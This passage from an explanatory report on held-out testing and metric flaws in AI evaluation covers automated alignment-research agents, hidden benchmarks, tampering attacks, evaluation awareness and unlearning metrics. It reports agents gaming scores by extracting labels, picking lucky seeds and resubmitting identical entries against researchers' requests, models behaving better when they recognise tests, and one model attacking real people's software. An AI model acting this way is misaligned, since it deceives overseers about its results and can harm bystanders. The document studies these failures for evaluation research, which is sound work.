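The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

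Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces. When an agent submitted its predictions, a remote server returned only the PGR.

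The server scored the predictions on test data that included examples from other sources, which the researchers describe as held out. But agents could submit as often as they liked and use each score to decide what to try next. The 0.97 is therefore a development score, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set.

The researchers also tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, changing the settings where needed but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code. These results make it unlikely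 that the main success was only luck on the chat data, though two methods are a small sample.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's own judgments well enough, since they tried only a simple choice between A and B. The null result is thus weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, but it shows that a high PGR on small models need not carry over to a production model.

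### Which of the agents' hacks fresh data would expose

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR that had little to do with learning from a weak teacher.

| What the agents did | Why the score rose | Would fresh data expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation | Some models fit the test examples by luck | Yes |
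| Changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted | The change in score revealed the correct label | Yes |
| Chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem | The most common answer was often correct | Only if the pattern is absent from the new data |
| Grouped code solutions by the model that had written them | Some models' solutions were correct more often | Only if the pattern is absent from the new data |
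| Wrote tests for the code and ran them | The tests showed whether the code worked | No |

Choosing lucky seeds is the same kind of overfitting as with the 40 settings in the chemistry example, repeated over several generations. Extracting labels is more deliberate, because the agents estimated which five test examples they were least sure of and used the server to find their labels, which don't help on new examples.

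The shortcuts that rely on the most common answer and on groupings of solutions are harder to detect. The researchers prepared a second test set for each task, with competition problems in mathematics and harder problems in coding. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these sets, evidently because the patterns persisted despite the change in source or difficulty. To expose the first shortcut, a tester would need problems on which the most common answer is often wrong. To expose the second, the tester could use solutions by models for which the agents' groupings no longer predict correctness.

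Running the code is different again, because it gives mostly correct labels for the right reason. An agent can run new code too, so a fresh score would confirm that its labels are accurate. But the study was about how a strong student could learn from a weak teacher, and someone has to read the method to notice that running the code bypasses both. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used hacks.

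The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test by copying the expected answers from saved results in their workspace. In a clean workspace without those files, the score was 68.1%, which exposed the problem. Wahi reports that a revised prompt using an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised a system's pass rate with that judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Fresh cases scored by the same judge would probably have shown much the same improvement and left this problem hidden.

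### Three runs, one with a saturated metric

In August 2026 a group of alignment researchers described three runs by teams of four to six Claude agents. The agents received a score on held-out material for each submission and could see everyone's results on a leaderboard. After the first few submissions, this material was no longer usefully held out.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as one linking red, dog and triangle, without harming its coherence. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team later reviewed points where it had paused the agents to ask what they were trying to do. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public metric and was optimizing the held-out score directly. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly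 noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping one would score well by chance.

This last tactic can work well. With the noise from the selection example (a standard deviation of about 0.7), submitting one unchanged method 50 times would raise its best score by about 1.6 points on average. Scoring the method once more and using only the new score would remove the whole gain.

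In the second run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. The metric reached its maximum almost immediately, by accident. Since they could no longer improve their score, the agents designed harder tests and used those to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to make the backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers judged this run the best of the three. A repeat with one fewer agent went similarly.

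The researchers suggest that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. A backdoor that survives training is a fairly concrete goal, and the agents could build their own tests for it. They were also still optimizing metrics, but ones they had designed themselves.

The third task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken hold among AI safety researchers. Language models judged the post. After about 150 submissions, its content had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they resubmitted it, hoping for a higher score. The researchers asked them to try something else, changed the scoring weights and supplied a different draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting.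 A repeat with another Claude model produced the same behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the agents to treat the task as a game.

### Larger codebooks at Amazon

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks of agent research on Amazon's book recommendations. In one of two systems, an agent developed a way to sort millions of books into clusters, with finer clusters inside coarser ones. The main metric, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books within a cluster are:

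0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3,

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities at the three levels. A random assignment scored 0.26 and a version tuned by hand scored 0.348. The agent's best version reached 0.735.

The agent found it could raise coherence by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available for labelling clusters. More codes produce smaller clusters, and books in a smaller cluster tend to be more alike. At the deeper levels, clusters shrank to one book each, which made them useless for browsing. The researchers responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of cluster usability. Even so, across 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, no version met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size together.

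Chandran and colleagues report that the agent never questioned whether the metric was right or the targets feasible. They call this "metric fixation" and consider it an open problem. But they acknowledge that the agent was only allowed to change the model and its settings, so the study doesn't show what it would have done if asked to criticize the metric. In the other system, an agent noticed without prompting that the model covered only about 17% of the books and designed a way to include the rest. That gap was visible in the statistics it had received.

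The agents could read the scoring program's output but not edit the program. This prevented tampering, but an agent could still inflate its score by gaming the metric, contrary to what the researchers argue, because the codebook trick worked without changing the program. The researchers also tested design choices, including larger codebooks, on more data before adopting them. Those tests can confirm that a gain in coherence persists at a larger scale, but not that anyone could use the clusters.

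The second system also showed a visible form of overfitting. Its metric was how often six recommendations included the customer's actual next purchase. The best result was 6.90%, compared with 3.79% for the hand-tuned version. The same model averaged 6.18% over 11 different dates, so part of the improvement came from a favourable date. Neither system's metric had been checked against customers' behaviour in live use when the paper appeared.

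### When the agent builds the benchmark

Agents can also search for a good test instead of a good method. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create benchmarks and revise them over ten rounds to make them difficult for other models, called solvers. Because the agent might produce tasks that were hard only for the solvers it was working against, the researchers also tested the benchmarks on solvers whose results the agent never saw.

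Held-out solvers can reveal that kind of overfitting. But a task with a broken file, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader gives every solver a low score. To address this, the researchers also required the agent to supply a solution that scored at least 0.9 under the real grader, and had a language model review each benchmark for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness.

With detailed human guidance, the agent built a benchmark on which the held-out solver scored 39.1 out of 100. The same solver scored 80 on a benchmark that an unaided agent chose and built. The guided benchmark also passed all the reviews, so it was probably not hard just because its tasks were broken. But the reviewer was the same model as the agent that built the benchmark, so the two may have missed the same faults.

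### Filtering methods without guiding the search

Some alignment researchers argue that a flawed test keeps its value if developers use it only to accept or reject finished models. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training recipes produce an aligned model. On a test for alignment, 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer trains models from randomly chosen recipes until one passes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this model is aligned are

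(10/90) × (90/10) = 1,

so the probability is 50%. If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, misaligned models may learn to pass it too, and the probability may stay near 10%.

The argument is sound under its assumptions, but filtering doesn't remove metric error. Even a search in which no score influenced the next attempt could have produced the method that scored 5. The metric did provide evidence, since the method's expected true value was 2, well above the average of 0, but its expected held-out score was 4.

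How much evidence a filter provides depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which good models pass divided by the rate at which bad ones do. If models that have lost their chemistry knowledge and models that hide it pass a multiple-choice test equally often, the ratio is 1, and a pass doesn't change the developer's odds that a model has lost the knowledge.

*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the argument, adds that successive attempts are rarely independent. The recipes may come from the same people and share the same mistakes, so each failure is evidence that the whole list is poor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the recipes work and a 50% chance that none do, which again averages 10%. The probability that a passing model is aligned is still 50% if it is the first one tested, but only about 21% if nine models failed before it.

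The reply also argues that training on a test is sometimes the better choice. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless, because every model now passes. The developer then has a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% from filtering. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise favours using some tests in training, but notes that tests are much more useful for evaluation when developers keep them out of training. Developers therefore have to decide which tests to train on and which to keep for evaluation.

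Wahi distinguishes selecting among a fixed generator's outputs from repeatedly revising against a fixed scorer. For research agents, the distinction depends on what they can see. An agent that never learns a test's result can't revise its methods in response. Once it receives the score and tries again, as in the weak-to-strong study, it is using the test to guide its search. Even an agent that sees no scores may tailor its methods to a test if it knows how the test works, as Volkswagen's engineers did.

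Limiting the feedback on each attempt to a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", gives less protection against a flawed metric than against overfitting. An agent needs many bits to fit the noise in a test set, because each one reveals little about the particular examples. A flaw such as the 20-point fault is the same on every example, so an agent that happens to exploit it may need only one "improved" to learn that doing so raises the score.

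## Which kinds of held-out material can expose a flaw

A held-out set can cover many topics, formats, attacks and situations and still fail to catch a metric that measures the wrong thing. Held-out scoring may have missed the flaws in the earlier examples because the testers chose their new material too narrowly, but broader material would not guarantee that they found every bad metric.

Varied held-out material can expose many flaws, because it gives a flaw more chances to differ in size between the two sets. But a tester always varies some things and keeps others fixed. A set of questions on forty branches of chemistry varies the topic, but if every question has four options, a model that guesses will pass the held-out check in all forty. Whether a held-out set is broad enough therefore depends on the flaw, which the tester may not know about.

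### Five things a tester can hold out

The table uses the chemistry team from the earlier examples, which wants to show that its model has lost hazardous knowledge.

| Held out | Example | What it can reveal | What it may share with the development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 200 more questions from the same pool | Overfitting to particular questions | The source, the format, the scoring rule and any flaw in them |
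| Datasets | Chemistry questions by other authors | Reliance on one source's topics, wording or format | Flaws common to such datasets, such as credit for refusing |
| Models | The same unlearning method on a larger model | A method that works only on the model used to develop it | The whole metric |
| Attacks | A way of extracting the knowledge that the team did not prepare for | A defence that works only against familiar attacks | The score that decides whether an attack succeeded |
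| Instruments | An audit by conversation in place of a questionnaire | Flaws peculiar to one way of measuring | The definition of the construct, the judge, or the model's awareness of a test |

Testing on held-out models is the weakest check on a metric. If a method teaches a model to refuse everything, it will probably do the same to a model ten times the size, and the refusal rate will be perfect on both. Scoring with a held-out instrument is the strongest check, although two instruments can still share a fault. It helps for the reason Campbell and Fiske gave for measuring one trait by several methods, which is that a score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait.

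### Ten alignment failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) held out datasets, models and an instrument in the same study. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten kinds of misbehaviour separately. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared their results. A monitoring model read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

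The agents optimized three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero.

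For each failure, one more benchmark was hidden from the agents. Its data was stored under a separate user account that their processes could not read, and they never received a score from it, unlike the agents in the weak-to-strong study.

| Failure | What was new in the hidden benchmark | Gap closed on the optimized benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures | 96% |
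| Deception | A different incentive to deceive | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | An agent that uses tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | Another family of disguises and another grader | 67% |
| Social bias | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Another law, from one of the same benchmarks | 57% |
| Power seeking | Unseen games from one of the same benchmarks | 41% |
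| Hallucination | Checking summaries against their sources | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Science questions | 39% |
| Sycophancy (caving to the user's opinion) | New questions, with pushback over several turns | 26% |

The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. For the remaining tests, the researchers picked the leading method with the best hidden score. They acknowledge that this made the hidden benchmark part of the selection, so they treated the next instrument as the real test.

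That instrument was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than no training for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. When the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted, and the trained models again did better in the audits.

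Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. In all seven cases, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The researchers do not treat this as a direct contest, because the comparison uses the optimized benchmarks, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and each agent result is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

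A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. Fresh samples would expose this. In ten, the agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. A hidden benchmark in another format might expose that. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard.

### One benchmark or several

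The best evidence for broad held-out testing comes from an experiment in which the researchers had one team of agents optimize for only one prompt injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. They then scored the team's best method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Role in this experiment | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Optimized | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Unseen | −11.9% |
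| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

The method barely helped or did harm on the two Tensor Trust benchmarks. Testing on these new datasets revealed the failure, which new samples from Open Prompt Injection would hardly have shown.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar outcome. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark, and all three raised their scores. But when each team's best method was tested on three benchmarks it had not optimized, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that had to improve several benchmarks did carry over to the hidden one. The hidden benchmarks in the main study were therefore informative, because a method that had learned only a benchmark's superficial features could have failed them.

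The same experiments show that a method can pass a single hidden benchmark without generalizing. The main study used InjecAgent as its hidden benchmark for prompt injection. The narrow method did well on InjecAgent but failed on both of the other unseen benchmarks, so it would have passed if the researchers had relied on InjecAgent alone. In the jailbreak experiment, each winner improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on two. So all four narrow methods would have looked general on at least one unseen benchmark. Holding out three datasets was far more informative than holding out one, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would be misleading.

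Adding datasets does not expose a flaw that all of them share. On HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that the researchers rejected because their models refused too many harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for the methods they accepted. On StrongREJECT, which uses different requests and a different grader, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Some rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A developer who optimized for HarmBench and held out StrongREJECT would probably have seen such a model score well on both. The researchers caught the problem because they had foreseen that a model could raise its score by refusing, so they measured compliance with harmless requests separately.

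### Where the audit and the benchmarks diverge

Petri differs from the benchmarks in format and scenario, so it can show whether a higher benchmark score still means better behaviour by another measure. Chen and colleagues used it to audit methods from different points on the leaderboard for two failures, with 100 conversations for each method. Lower Petri scores mean safer behaviour.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
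|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked method for deception improved every optimized benchmark at least slightly, but it scored significantly worse than no training on the audit. From the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard, benchmark and audit scores improved together. Above the middle, benchmark scores kept rising but audit scores hardly moved.

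This looks like the start of the pattern in the reward model experiments, in which a proxy kept rising after the goal had stopped improving. The researchers offer three explanations that their data can't separate. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached the limit of what they can learn in half an hour of training, or the gains may be continuing too slowly to see. With four methods for each of two failures, none of these is firmly established. Without a second measure, the researchers would have had no reason to look for an explanation, because the benchmark scores alone showed steady progress.

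An instrument can no longer expose a metric's flaw once agents optimize for that instrument's score. In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week improving larger models (32 and 72 billion parameters) with Petri itself as the metric. The highest-scoring attempt on the 32-billion model reached 48.0 on a combined measure of ten kinds of harm, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused harmless requests. The best attempt they accepted scored 21.6. Of the 73 attempts they rejected in that run, 69 failed the check for excessive refusal. Scoring new Petri conversations only for harm would probably still have ranked the rejected model as safer than the accepted one.

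In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here too, both the score the agent worked to improve and the score in the comparison came from Petri, so the two models may be further apart on other measures than those figures suggest.

### What the checks kept the same

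Every hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the optimized ones. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, which the researchers distinguish from lying on instruction. They wanted to know whether a fix carried over to new situations, and a benchmark for a different mechanism would have made that harder to tell. Petri's instructions also named the mechanism, so the audits stayed within it. This design is reasonable for a claim about lying under pressure, but too narrow for a claim about deception in general, because the optimized benchmarks, the hidden one and the audit all left out the same other kinds of deception. Adding more material under the same rule would not have filled that gap.

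The audits also used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge. If that model fails to detect a subtle form of dishonesty, it is unlikely to write a scenario that elicits that behaviour and may not mark it down when it occurs. A different judge would have made the audits more independent, though models trained on similar data may miss similar forms of dishonesty.

To check that the methods had not damaged the models, Chen and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, the arithmetic set GSM8K, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method only if its 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. They note that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

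Some ability was probably lost. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. If each score were as likely to rise as to fall, and the ten were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. They aren't fully independent, because the runs used five base models and one set of prompts, but noise is still a poor explanation. The rule was also lenient, since two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. With samples of this size, a standard test of the difference would flag drops of about 8 to 9 points or more, which probably includes the five largest.

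The researchers relied on benchmarks in response to the concern that automated research is dangerous where people must judge the results, because people can miss an agent's errors. In their setting, they reply, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. An agent can't raise its score on a fixed benchmark through persuasion, and other researchers can repeat the measurement. These advantages mainly concern reliability, however, and some of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader. The researchers also looked for evidence of validity by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark to check that it drew out the intended behaviour.

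In their list of limitations, Chen and colleagues describe all their evaluations, including Petri, as only proxies for misalignment in real use. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic adds, in its summary of the study, that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists, and no choice of held-out benchmark can cover those. The study is good evidence that agents can find methods whose benefits extend well beyond the benchmarks they optimized, but it does not establish how much less the trained models would deceive people in real use.

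### Holding out attacks

Testing a defence against misuse requires new attacks as well as new questions, but testers can't collect attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks of a different kind could stand in for future attacks.

One study tested whether eleven attacks could recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each produced by one of eight unlearning methods meant to remove that knowledge. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its internal activity, deleting some of its weights or briefly retraining it. The score for every attack was the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

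The unlearning method that best balanced forgetting and general ability lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%. The best of the five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%, so the model would have looked robust to a tester who held out each prompt attack in turn. The best tampering attack raised accuracy to 66%.

Models that were more vulnerable to tampering, whether by disturbing their internal activity, deleting weights or retraining them on harmless text, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. The stronger of two retraining attacks that used biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, then supplied an attack that most of the researchers could not access. Retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

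This is probably because attacks that look different exploit related weaknesses. When the researchers analysed how much each attack recovered from each model, three factors accounted for 89% of the variation. If one attack easily recovers suppressed knowledge, others often do too. That supports holding out attacks, particularly a whole class of them, because resisting one more prompt is little evidence that a defence developed against prompts will resist other kinds of attack.

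It is less clear how far this extends. The 65 models are mostly snapshots of eight methods at different stages, all applied to one base model, so they provide fewer than 65 independent cases. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks with nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. Even in the unlearning experiment, the institute's attack beat retraining on five models, and an attack that exploits an unrelated weakness could do so on many more. Tampering can also overstate what users could extract, and the 66% figure may do so greatly for a company that keeps its weights private.

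The unlearning experiment also judged all eleven attacks by the same multiple-choice score, which can rise without any gain in usable knowledge. The researchers reduced one form of this risk by designing each attack to work on any question, so that it could not simply force the answer to a particular one. Holding out attacks tests whether a defence lasts, but not whether the score used to judge the attacks measures knowledge.

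### When a model recognises the test

Benchmarks, audits and prompt attacks all measure how a model behaves during a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves badly in 20% of real cases but, because it recognises tests, in only 2% of test cases. An optimized benchmark, a hidden benchmark and an audit will each give about 2%. The gap between their scores is zero, although the metric error is 18 points on all three.

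Models now commonly recognize evaluations in at least some settings. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility does not necessarily change what a model does.

There is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These numbers come from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that they don't measure how large the change was or whether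 it made the model look better or worse.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did measure a change in a small experiment. The related model Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The previous version went only from 57% to 53%. The experimenter calls the work very tentative, and chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, so a typical cue may have a smaller effect.

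Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions, and the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. This may fit with the result for Fable 5.2, because the line in that experiment also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

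In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more signs of evaluation awareness. A judge rated these signs from 1 to 10, and the untrained models scored 1.000 and 1.002, so they showed almost none. But the judge read only the conversations, so it would have missed a model that recognised the audit without showing it. The ten main runs used much smaller models, for which this danger is probably lower.

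To expose this flaw, a tester needs material that changes how aware the model is of being tested. Another benchmark works only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Hsu and Arnesen used decisions from real use, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the Volkswagens on the road. This method requires real situations similar enough to the test to compare, and developers hope that such situations never arise for the gravest failures.

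Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In later simulations, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators count such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation, because a model that is wrong about this can harm real people.

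## Tests aimed at the metric itself

New datasets, attacks and instruments expose a flaw in the metric only if it affects them differently from the development set. Researchers can instead test the metric directly on *known-truth models*, which they build to have or lack the property being measured, and check whether it gives the right answer. A held-out set gives another measurement of V + b, the true value plus the metric's error. With a known-truth model, researchers already know V, so they can subtract it to find b.

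Before unlearning anything, the chemistry team could train one small model on the hazardous texts and another without them, then give both the multiple-choice questions. If the two models scored alike, the questions would not measure the knowledge. The team could also train a model that knows the chemistry but guesses whenever it sees four options. That model would score 25%, the same as one that had never read the texts, which would show that the metric cannot distinguish between them.

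### Sixty models with a known history

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built 60 known-truth models from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They used TOFU because its authors are fictitious, so a model can know about them only if it was trained on them. The knowledge to be detected came from 400 questions and answers about a tenth of these authors.

Thirty models learned these facts, some from the original answers, some from paraphrases and some from invented biographies. Of the thirty that did not, some trained only on the remaining authors, some also saw the same 400 questions with wrong answers, and some read biographies of real celebrities instead. The researchers also varied the learning rate and the length of training. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting something incidental, such as whether a model has seen the questions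 before.

They then scored all 60 models with each of 12 metrics and measured how well each metric separated the two groups, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows how many models with the knowledge a metric detects, and how many without it the metric wrongly flags, as the cut-off changes. The area under it has a simple meaning. If S₊ is the score of a random model with the knowledge and S₋ the score of a random model without it, then

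AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋).

For example, suppose three models with the knowledge score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a model from the first group with one from the second. The model with the knowledge scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the area is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1, and a metric unrelated to the knowledge gives about 0.5.

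ROUGE, a widely used score for the overlap between a model's answer and the correct text, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs containing one model from each, and ROUGE ranked about 190 of them in the wrong order. One reason is that it counts matching words even when they don't state the fact being tested. If the correct answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", a model that gives the wrong name in the same sentence still matches five of the seven words.

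The estimate is fairly rough. If the 60 models were independent, an area of 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the models share one starting point and a few datasets.

### Lower precision and retraining

An unlearned model may differ from both groups, because it may have the knowledge without showing it. Dorna and colleagues therefore ran a second test on about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. Nobody knows whether these models still have the knowledge, so the researchers altered them and checked whether the metric's result held.

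One alteration was quantization, which here means storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 16. Quantization adds no knowledge to a model, so if the score rises afterwards, the earlier score was probably too low. The researchers divide the score before quantization by the score after it and cap the result at 1.

The other alteration was to retrain the model on the forgotten questions and answers for one pass. Any model will learn something from this, so the researchers gave the same lesson to a reference model that had never seen the material. They calculate

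R = min(Δ_ref / Δ_unl, 1),

where Δ is the rise in the score. If the reference model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, then R is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model was partly remembering. They leave out models that lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that the metric still classed as having the knowledge.

ROUGE scored 0.93 for quantization but only 0.48 for retraining. The best overall metric was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest exactly. It scored 0.92 for separation, 0.95 for quantization and 0.68 for retraining. The researchers combined the results with a harmonic mean, which penalises a low score on any one test. Without that penalty, a metric that always returned the same number would look good because it never changed.

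Retraining can itself serve as a metric, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment. Dorna and colleagues would reserve it for final audits, because an outside auditor may not have the access to the weights or the extra computation it requires.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (May 2026), Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 metrics, including their own Unlearning Depth Score. They used 60 known-truth models of the same design and 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods.

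Their score uses three models: a full model that learned the facts, a reference model that never saw them, and the unlearned model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each position in the text. The researchers run a question and its correct answer through the full model. At one layer, they substitute numbers from one of the other two models at the positions where the full model predicts the answer, then let the full model finish the calculation. This is called activation patching. If the substituted numbers encode the fact, the full model should still give the correct answer a high probability.

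Let A_l be the fall in the answer's average log-probability when the numbers at layer l come from the reference model, and B_l the fall when they come from the unlearned model. For one question, the score is

UDS = Σ A_l × clip(B_l / A_l, 0, 1) / Σ A_l,

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums cover only layers where A_l exceeds 0.05. The overall score is the average across questions. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model carries no more of it than the reference model.

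Suppose A is 2.0 at one layer and 1.0 at another, and B is 0.5 at the first and 1.0 at the second. The first layer has lost a quarter of the knowledge and the second has lost all of it. The score is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.5. The first layer has twice the weight because replacing its numbers does twice as much damage.

The reference model works as a control. The full model may recover part of an answer from positions the researchers left untouched, but this effect is the same whichever model supplies the numbers. Lee and colleagues also scored models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forgotten material. At the smallest model size, the scores were 0.153 and 0.496, respectively.

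The score had an area of 0.971 on the known-truth models, the highest of the 20, and scored 0.968 for quantization and 0.900 for retraining. Its lead in separation over Truth Ratio, which came second with 0.947, is small, since an area near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03 even if the models are independent. ROUGE scored 0.722 here and 0.79 in the earlier study, which also suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little. The score's lead over Truth Ratio is far larger for retraining, where Truth Ratio scored 0.234.

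A common shortcut called the logit lens converts a layer's numbers directly into words. For a question whose answer was "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while patching gave 0.209. The unlearning method had apparently changed how the model represented the fact, so the logit lens could no longer decode it, but the model's later layers still could.

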